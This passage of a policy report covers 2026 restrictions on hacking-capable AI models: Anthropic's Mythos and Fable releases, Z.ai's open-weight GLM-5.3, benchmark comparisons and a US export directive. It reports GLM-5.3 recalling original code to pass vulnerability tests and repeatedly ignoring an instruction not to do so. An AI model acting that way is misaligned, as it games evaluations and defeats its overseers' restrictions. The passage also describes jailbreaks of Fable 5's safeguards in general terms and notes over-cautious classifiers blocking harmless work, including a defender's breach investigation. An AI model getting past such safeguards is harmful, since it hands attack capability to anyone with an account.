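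In August Anthropic announced another $35 million in credits for open-source security, some of it for patching and automation (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Credits pay for more use of the model, which can also write patches, but maintainers still need time to review those patches.

### One model under two names

On 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released its successor in two forms. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Glasswing partners could upgrade to Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks the safeguards against hacking. In most cases, Mythos 5 was as good as Mythos Preview or somewhat better. Anthropic charged the same for both new models, $10 for a million tokens of input and $50 for a million of output, which was 60% below its prices for Mythos Preview.

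Fable 5 relies on classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for risky requests. If they detect a request related to hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told of the switch. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company deliberately made the classifiers too cautious, so the weaker model also answered some harmless questions, including most harmless questions about biology and chemistry.

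A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. It now judged its own safeguards strong enough. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, outside testers found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many kinds of harmful request). But AISI had made progress towards one during a short test, and Anthropic thought it probably couldn't rule out universal jailbreaks completely. It aimed to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it could catch attackers before they did much harm.

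With Fable 5, Anthropic mainly restricted what people could do with its strongest model rather than who could use it. Programmers and researchers gained a great deal. But an outsider who wanted the model's hacking ability no longer had to get into a partner's account, because anyone could open their own and try to get past the classifiers. Since Anthropic kept the weights, it could still fix the classifiers or ban the user. A few days after the release, a US government order forced it to suspend both models temporarily.

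### The Mythos models since June

Anthropic has kept the same division in later versions. On 1 September it made Fable 5.1 public and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again share the same underlying model. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview (Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

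Far more people can now benefit from the restricted models. Since August, business customers have been able to scan their code with a Mythos model through Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but cannot give the model other instructions. On 6 October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a larger scheme with three levels of access. Individuals, such as independent researchers, can apply for the lowest level with an identity document, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The two higher levels are open only to organisations, with limits of 75 and 25 users. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest level together with the US government (Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026)).

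Mythos Preview's abilities are no longer exceptional. It scored 29.2% on CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a complete attack. Anthropic's figures for November were 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 67.6% for Opus 5.5, a public model tested with its safeguards switched off. The tests may have changed in between, but the gap is large. The public can use Opus 5.5 only with its safeguards on. But anyone with enough hardware can download GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with hacking ability similar to Mythos Preview's, and run it without safeguards.

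## GLM-5.3: similar hacking ability on anyone's own servers

Z.ai weakened the restriction on Mythos Preview by training and releasing its own model, GLM-5.3, without access to Anthropic's weights. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights on 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and 80 days after it released Mythos 5. Anthropic had expected a rival to need 6 to 18 months, but Z.ai took less than five. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-5.5, Z.ai let anyone download the weights.

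GLM-5.3 is the most direct test so far of the argument that one equivalent model is enough to undo a restriction. The result depends on how similar it is to the restricted model and how many people can run it.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai held the weights back because GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Baptista and Chen noticed that the announcement used language similar to that of Project Glasswing. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told them this was, to Wagner's knowledge, the first time a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety reasons for delaying a release of weights.

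Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training came with the published weights, because the screening and monitoring work only on servers that Z.ai controls. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once they had the weights. The safeguards proved weak in later tests.

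Two weeks also gave other companies little time to prepare, compared with the 90 days that maintainers usually get to fix a single flaw.

Z.ai had not needed much time to build the model either. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, says the company started from the same base model as GLM-5.2, released on 16 June. All the improvement came from post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on huge amounts of text. Axios reported that Z.ai had let the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments, and the company had also trained it on answers from American models. The model card describes the hacking ability as "emergent" and says it developed faster than Z.ai expected.

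GLM-5.3 shows that a developer with a good base model can greatly improve the model's hacking skills in two months without repeating its initial training. Initial training requires the most computing power, which is why some people expect expensive chips to keep others from matching a restricted model.

### What each hacking test measures

In Z.ai's own comparison, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's best model on one test and far lower on another.

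| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, Z.ai's figures | 77.2% | 84.5% | Not listed | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench, Z.ai's figures | 24.4% | 54.4% | Not listed | 78.0% |
| ExploitBench, US government's figures from July | 21.4% | Not yet released | 57.2% | Not listed |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 with a six-hour limit | 39 | 130 | Not listed | 247 |
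| Working browser exploits, Anthropic's study | Not listed | 50 | 56 | Not listed |

The model card attributes the figures in the last column to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, but eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the CyberGym and ExploitBench scores to Mythos 5. Fable 5 normally passes hacking requests to Opus 4.8, which scored 40.0% on ExploitBench, so the 78.0% score probably came from the stronger model running without that safeguard.

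CyberGym tests models on 1,507 known flaws. For each one, the model receives the vulnerable program and a description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. This skill is useful, but the test doesn't require the model to discover an unknown flaw or take over a computer. An analysis on the Italian site noze, also titled *GLM-5.3*, illustrates the difference between triggering known flaws and finding new ones with a result from the CyberGym paper, in which people checked 759 crashes and confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws.

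GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym is about ten tasks, which could be due to chance. The test also no longer separates the leading models well. All eight models in Z.ai's comparison scored between 77% and 85%. Opus 4.8 was less than six points behind Mythos 5 on CyberGym, but 38 points behind on ExploitBench.

ExploitBench tests later stages of an attack than CyberGym does. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixed it, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. According to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the score is the percentage of 16 milestones that the model reaches, from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses.

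A model can therefore earn a respectable score without completing an attack. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32% but never reached the final milestone, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The strongest models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Size did not decide the result, since Kimi K3 has almost four times as many weights as GLM-5.3.

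### The model from April and the model from June

GLM-5.3 should be compared with Mythos Preview, not Mythos 5, to judge how long the restriction on Mythos Preview lasted. CAISI gave Mythos Preview 57.2% on ExploitBench in July. Its method differed from Z.ai's, but both organisations tested GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8, and Z.ai scored them two to three points higher. Subtracting that difference from Z.ai's 54.4% for GLM-5.3 gives about 52%, which is slightly below Mythos Preview's score and more than double CAISI's score for GLM-5.2.

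Anthropic's own researchers reached a similar conclusion in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Counting only complete, working browser exploits, they found that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (about 14%). A difference of six could easily be chance. They wrote that Project Glasswing had given defenders a head start on attackers with similar models, but that "those models have now arrived."

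Anthropic has an interest in portraying a competitor's open model as dangerous, but it also had to admit that a model it had kept from the public was no longer exceptional. Government testers broadly support its account. CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to write exploits was more than double that of the previous model, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

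It is less clear how well GLM-5.3 can carry out a complete intrusion. The security company Irregular gave it 13 simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once. In those three, it moved from one machine to others and repaired its own scripts when they failed. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Closed models had begun a similar progression eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

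When Irregular hid flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, the model recalled the original code from its training in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original can find the flaw by comparing the two versions, but it can't do this for a flaw that nobody has found yet. Closed models also recall original code, so this casts doubt on the absolute scores from tests that use public code more than on the models' ranking.

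GLM-5.3 was therefore roughly as good at writing exploits as the model Anthropic restricted in April, but not as good as the stronger one it restricted in June. KrASIA points out that Z.ai's gains were in a fairly narrow set of skills and do not mean it has overtaken Anthropic or OpenAI in general. A narrow gain was enough here because writing exploits was also where Mythos Preview had stood out most.

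### How far open models trail closed ones

The usual way to measure how far an open model lags behind closed ones is to find the earliest closed model that performed as well and compare their release dates, so the result depends on which tests measure performance.

In July AISI compared GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models on 70 short tasks, such as analysing a program without its source code. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months before. AISI also ran it ten times on the 32-step network attack that Mythos Preview had completed. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI considers this second result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. In 2025 open models had lagged closed ones by 6 to 10 months.

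CAISI combined several tests using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates task difficulty and model ability together. It found that GLM-5.2 was similar to models from four months earlier in hacking and six months earlier in general ability. Another study used 291 tasks, with time estimates that ten professional hackers helped calibrate. It put an earlier model, GLM-5, 5.7 months behind, according to a summary of the newsletter Import AI on 4o4-ai.

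| Who measured it | What they measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Several hacking tests combined | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

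Epoch AI also combines many tests into one index of general ability and averages the lag over the months since January. The average doesn't show the large uncertainty about individual models. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6.

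Epoch AI's separate hacking index, on which Mythos Preview was well ahead of trend, consists mostly of tests of how well a model can write exploits. Epoch's October estimate of six to seven months is longer than AISI's result for short tasks and closer to AISI's result for simulated attacks.

Open models tend to look better on public tests than on private ones. Across 17 tests of various abilities, they were 4 to 6 months behind closed models on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones, measured from when a closed model first reached a certain score to when an open model did. One likely reason is that developers train their models on material that resembles well-known tests or contains their answers. But the private figure may be too high, because private testers often use outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret from the developer, and a faulty set-up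 can lower an open model's score.

GLM-5.3 came 143 days, or 4.7 months, after Mythos Preview, which is within AISI's range. AISI had warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In writing exploits, GLM-5.3 repeated that jump about as quickly as open models had matched smaller advances.

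### Why the real lag is longer

All these figures count from the day a developer released or announced its model, so they leave out the time the developer already had it. If a company finishes a model in January, announces it in April, and an open equivalent appears in August, the measured lag is four months, but the company had the ability seven months before the public did. *Fortune* had reported on Mythos Preview before its announcement, so GLM-5.3 was more than 143 days behind the finished model.

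The measurements also leave out current gaps, so a closed model that is far ahead affects the average only once an open model has caught up. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, Mythos 5 had been ahead of it on ExploitBench for 80 days, and nobody could yet know how long that lead would last.

The longer figure matters to a company that wants to protect a commercial lead. It makes little difference to defenders, because a bank or hospital cannot prepare with a model it doesn't know about. They can start preparing only when they get access, which was in April for Glasswing's launch partners and in June or later for many other organisations.

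### What it takes to run a copy

At 8 bits per weight, GLM-5.3's 753 billion weights take up about 753 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could download in under two hours. Z.ai also published a smaller version, Flash. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Flash has 320 billion weights and that Z.ai released it under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

| Model | 16 bits per weight | 8 bits per weight | 4 bits per weight |
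|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 1,506 GB | 753 GB | 377 GB |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 640 GB | 320 GB | 160 GB |

These sizes cover only the weights, and the hardware also needs memory for the text the model is processing. The 8-bit version of GLM-5.3 runs on eight B200 chips. A 4-bit version of Flash could fit on three H100s, an older chip, which would cost about $75,000 in total at early 2025 prices.

Rounding a model's weights to 8 bits seems to reduce its ability only slightly. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the 8-bit version on rented servers, because Z.ai appeared to use that version for its own customers. CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's published tests and got matching results. Rounding to 4 bits is more likely to reduce ability, though Mistral's leaked model still performed well after compression.

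If a suitable chip rents for $4 an hour, an illustrative figure, eight of them cost $768 a day. A criminal group or a medium-sized company could afford this, but it is poor value for occasional use. AISI estimated that a simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 at Z.ai's own prices, so $768 would pay for almost 17 such attacks through a hosted service. A private copy makes financial sense for people who use it constantly. Others pay extra for privacy, for example to protect patient records or hide a crime.

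Many people will use GLM-5.3 through other companies that host open models, rather than through Z.ai or on a private server. These hosts can keep records and ban customers, but Z.ai can't make them do so, and a customer who dislikes one host's rules can look for another with fewer.

The cost of a task varies widely with its difficulty. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* puts the cost of finding one real flaw at $0.15. Writing an exploit costs more, but the smaller Flash model built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, according to Anthropic figures reported by the French news site Le Fil IA (2026).

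### What Z.ai can no longer do

Z.ai can't see what people do with private copies of GLM-5.3, cut off their access, or warn their victims. Its release of GLM-5.4 in November did not affect the copies people already had.

Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that this matters most for established criminal groups, which rely on a large underground economy where some people sell access to hacked networks and others move the money. No single task holds these groups back, so a private model that helps with many tasks could change their work more than a highly skilled specialist would. Saxe imagines hackers supervising teams of AI agents and checking on them only occasionally. On this view, the restriction on Mythos Preview had already lost some of its value in June, when Z.ai published the weaker GLM-5.2.

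### What defenders gain

Defenders can run private copies too, so they no longer have to apply to Anthropic or OpenAI for access to strong models. In the summer of 2026, for example, Hugging Face was investigating a breach that involved OpenAI's models, and the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help. It used GLM-5.2 instead, Axios reported.

The refusals are understandable, because an investigator has to examine malicious code and work out what an intruder did next, so the questions can look much like an attacker's. Programmes for approved defenders are meant to solve this problem. Anthropic has since set a target of two days for individual applications, but even that is a long wait during a breach. Hugging Face had a reason to publicise the episode, since its business depends on open models, but safeguards against attackers did hinder a defender in this case.

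Open models are also cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid an average of $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. The difference was larger for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A volunteer who maintains a small program may be able to afford the open models but not Opus.

In Semgrep's test, about 82% of the flaws GLM-5.3 reported were real, compared with 68% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 cost $1.04 per real flaw, seven times as much as GLM-5.3. Both models missed about six out of seven flaws, so neither can replace other kinds of checking. Semgrep sells security tools and ran the test itself.

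GLM-5.3 found slightly fewer flaws in that test than GLM-5.2 had. It gained modestly on CyberGym and a lot on ExploitBench. Together, these results suggest that it improved much more at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Defenders who only want to search their code might do nearly as well with the older model. But exploits can also help defenders by proving that a flaw is serious enough to fix first.

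Z.ai said its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including the Linux kernel, and it rated more than 1,000 of them as high or critical severity. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. These reports go to many of the same overworked volunteers who were already struggling with Anthropic's reports, so finding more flaws will help only if somebody has time to write and check the patches.

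Running its own copy of the model also gives a company more privacy. To look for flaws in its software, the company has to show the model its source code, and the resulting list of flaws would be valuable to a thief. With its own copy, it doesn't have to send the code or the list to a developer. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed customers' requests to Claude, so this concern is more than theoretical. A company that rents its servers still has to trust the data centre's operator.

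People who have their own copy of a model also depend less on decisions made elsewhere. When a US government order suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, their users had to wait or switch to another model. Nobody could have suspended a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 in the same way.

Researchers also benefit from published weights. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own servers without using Z.ai's service. When CAISI and AISI examined Kimi K3 in July, before Moonshot had published the weights, they could run only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Some of AISI's safety research also requires weights because it studies what happens inside a model.

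Defenders should still supervise GLM-5.3 closely. In one set of tests, Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably the model follows restrictions before giving it more freedom.

### Fixes that reveal the flaw

Finding and patching flaws, as Project Glasswing's partners did, can also help attackers for a while. Open-source projects often publish a fix in their code before ordinary users receive the update. Anyone who reads the change can learn where the flaw was and attack people who haven't updated yet. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) tested this with Firefox. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Each exploit needed only one click from the victim.

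Attackers have long studied patches this way, but the work used to require a specialist. At $1,000, many more people can afford to try, and they don't need a model that is good at discovering flaws. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview could remove old flaws from their software, but every new patch reveals a flaw that attackers can try to exploit before users install the update. A browser that updates itself within days is much less exposed than hospital equipment that somebody has to update by hand.

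### Misuse since the release

No publicly documented attack has been traced to GLM-5.3. The closest case came in August, shortly before Z.ai published the weights, when researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Axios did not say which model the agents ran on. Two months earlier, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had reported that much of the malware made with AI was still poor.

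Three months without a known case of misuse is mildly reassuring, especially after warnings that such models would quickly lead to disaster. It would be stronger evidence if anyone were in a position to see misuse. Anthropic could describe some of the best-known cases of AI-assisted hacking because the attackers had used Claude on Anthropic's servers. A victim who finds an intruder's code usually can't tell whether a model wrote it, let alone which one. Criminals also need time to adopt new tools, and investigators often discover an intrusion months after it began.

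## The US government decides who may use a model, June 2026

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, its new public model, and Claude Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners. Both models became unavailable within an evening, which was possible because they ran only on Anthropic's servers. Two weeks after the order, the government asked OpenAI to limit a new model to government-approved customers.

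### A voluntary review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The White House had shelved a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The draft would have given the government 90 days to examine a model before its release. The signed order cut this to 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

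The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified test of hacking ability. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the first outside users. The government's access comes before the developer offers the model to "other trusted partners", so officials would see a new hacking model before the companies that are supposed to defend themselves with it. Many news reports described this as a review before public release, which is later than the order specifies.

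The order also says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence, so in principle a developer could decline to take part. Other parts are meant to widen access. They direct CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, and set up a clearing house to coordinate searching for software flaws and distributing patches.

### The directive of 12 June

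Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The reason for the letter, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, was that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models.

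The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, a major backer of Anthropic. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The administration said Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

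Anthropic disputed this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), complaining that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had heard only a verbal account of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws.

### Why a rule about nationality shut out everyone

Lutnick's directive did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. An online service can estimate a user's location from an internet address, but not the user's citizenship. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It therefore switched both models off for all users.

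Even a good identity check would have left a legal risk. Suppose 50,000 foreign nationals in the United States use a model and the check catches 99% of them. The other 500 would get through, and each could count as a violation. Many requests also come from programs that other companies have built on Claude, and those companies may never have checked their users' nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told companies to consider whether they needed controls on the nationality of their AI users.

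The rule comes from export law, which may treat a company's release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". A laboratory that knows each of its foreign engineers can manage this rule, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that it applies to customers of a hosted model. The Commerce Department has usually understood a release as handing over something that reveals the technology, such as source code, and has classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Fable 5's users send questions and get answers, but never see the weights. The argument for a deemed export is much stronger for Anthropic employees who work with the weights directly.

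The department could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release. The essay compares this with compiled software, which the deemed-export rule doesn't cover even though people can, with a lot of work, reconstruct source code from it. The comparison may understate the problem, because Chinese developers have distilled Claude on a very large scale. But that is a reason to control bulk use, and the directive also barred a foreign student who wanted to ask a single question.

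The letter also cited as its legal basis a rule about military intelligence users from a specific group of countries, but it applied to foreigners of every nationality. A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June. The government withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether using a hosted model counts as an export.

### Two announcements on 26 June

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at the time, along with two cheaper versions. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had asked it to begin with a small group of partners and that it had told officials who they were. The Associated Press described the government's role more strongly, reporting that only customers the administration had approved could use the model. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*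 (2026), there were about 20 of these customers, and OpenAI did not name them.

OpenAI complied but objected that such a process should not "become the long-term default". It said that the limit kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, defenders and foreign partners, and that it was cooperating because this seemed the surest way to a wide release within weeks. OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploit writing. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete exploit by itself.

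This time the government made a request rather than issuing an export order. But a company that had just watched a competitor lose two models overnight had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that same day that the supposedly voluntary programme had become a system of involuntary approval.

Hours later, Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 could return for some customers. Lutnick's new letter removed the licence requirement for a list of organisations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reported that the list included large American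 companies and government agencies.

Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the version without safeguards against hacking came back before the version with them. Ease of enforcement seems to explain this order better than the danger of the model's abilities does, because officials could review a list of named organisations, while anybody could open an account to use Fable 5.

### How the restrictions ended

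Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Some users complained that the model performed worse after its return, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

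The government also obtained promises from Anthropic. DW reported that, according to Lutnick, the company had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. Anthropic published a longer list of commitments, saying it would give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to help with testing, provide computing power for government research, and share its reports on attackers before publishing them.

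OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved it. Quartz (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, had evaluated the model and that OpenAI had sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the process a "collaborative back and forth" and said the Commerce Secretary, the Treasury Secretary and the National Cyber Director took part. He also confirmed that talks continued about the government taking a stake in OpenAI, which would make it part-owner of a company whose models it was judging.

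| Model | What the government did | How the restriction ended | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Export directive on 12 June, after which nobody could use the model | Controls lifted on 30 June, access back on 1 July | 19 days |
| Mythos 5, listed organisations | The same directive | Licence requirement removed on 26 June | 14 days |
| Mythos 5, other partners | The same directive | Controls lifted on 30 June, but many partners still had to wait | At least 27 days for some |
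| GPT-5.6 | Request to limit the release, about 20 customers from 26 June | Public release on 9 July | 13 days |

On 9 July, nine days after the export controls ended, Mythos 5 was still available only to a small group of American organisations. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to restore access for its other partners, including foreign ones.

Officials imposed the restriction in each of these cases, and it ended because they lifted it, not because of a leak or a rival's model. The episode shows how much control a government has over models that exist only on a few companies' servers, but it is poor evidence of how long such a restriction could withstand theft or competition.

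### The security case

There is a serious argument for the directive. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the best hacking tool Anthropic had. A bypass that worked on many kinds of request would have given that tool to anyone with an account. Officials who cannot tell within a day how many kinds of request a bypass works on have some reason to stop access first and investigate afterwards, because a break-in, unlike a suspension of access, cannot be undone.

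Anthropic gave the same task to weaker models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws that Fable 5 had found, and every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. The bypass therefore added almost no risk.

Anthropic had a stake in this result, but Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, came to a similar view. After reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research, he saw no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). He added that almost nobody in the security industry thought the directive had a factual basis.

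Officials could have quickly tried the same requests on other models. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision had not gone through a review by several agencies and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score each jailbreak on four things: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work an attacker needs to use it, and how easily other people could discover it. Amazon's technique would score very low on the first. Such a scale would give officials a threshold for acting, provided someone other than the model's developer does the scoring.

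Anthropic wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law by Congress. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, criticized the lack of such a process: "No law. No process. No oversight." The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* also calls for legislation, because a later administration can easily undo what this one decides by itself.

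### Foreign staff and allied countries

The suspension was an inconvenience for most customers, who lost a model they had used for three days but could still use Anthropic's other models. More unusually, Anthropic's foreign employees could not use their own company's best models for two weeks.

The loss was more serious for defenders abroad. Anthropic had extended Project Glasswing to more countries ten days before its foreign partners lost access to the programme's newest model. Axios reported that the shutdown weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. Those allies had broken no rules and had no way to appeal.

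*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence research institute RUSI, accepts that powerful models warrant attention from security agencies and that different users may reasonably get different levels of access. It objects that a few officials now make these decisions by criteria that nobody outside can see. It asks who sets the levels, by what published standard, and what a user who is refused access can do about it. The European Union's AI Office can also demand access to models, but it does so under published articles of the AI Act.

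RUSI also worries that without a common standard, each developer has to negotiate with the government alone. A developer that the government has already labelled a security risk, as the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic, is in a weak position to refuse.

### A finished framework that few people have read

Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that the agencies completed the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. On 4 August officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and several smaller companies, but the White House had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to regulating such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

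Keeping the hacking tests secret is easy to defend, since a developer that knew the questions could train for them. The reason for keeping the procedure secret is less clear, and companies that missed the briefing have to decide whether to join a scheme they have not read. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that officials largely left out open-source developers. Yet review before release matters most for developers that publish their weights, because they cannot recall them afterwards.

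In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know: which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops a developer from sharing a model with other governments. A ban on sharing would affect foreign testers such as AISI. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes the framework as voluntary in name only.

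By late November the Commerce Department's June controls had long since ended, and access to the newest Mythos model depended on Anthropic's own vetting programmes. The government reviews only some of the applicants to those programmes. But it has shown that it can halt a release by letter, and it has not given up that power.

### Did the orders push users to Chinese models?

David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, warned that limiting access to American models would undercut the president's strategy for winning the AI race. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he wrote, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. RANE, a company that analyses political risk, likewise expected the limits to slow American developers and help Chinese ones sell abroad, in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

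The delays in June were short compared with the American lead. The low end of the estimates for that lead in hacking is four months, and OpenAI waited 13 days, about a tenth of that. A full 30-day review before every release would take about a quarter of the four months. The lead would shrink by less than that, because a developer can keep training its next model while officials examine the last one.

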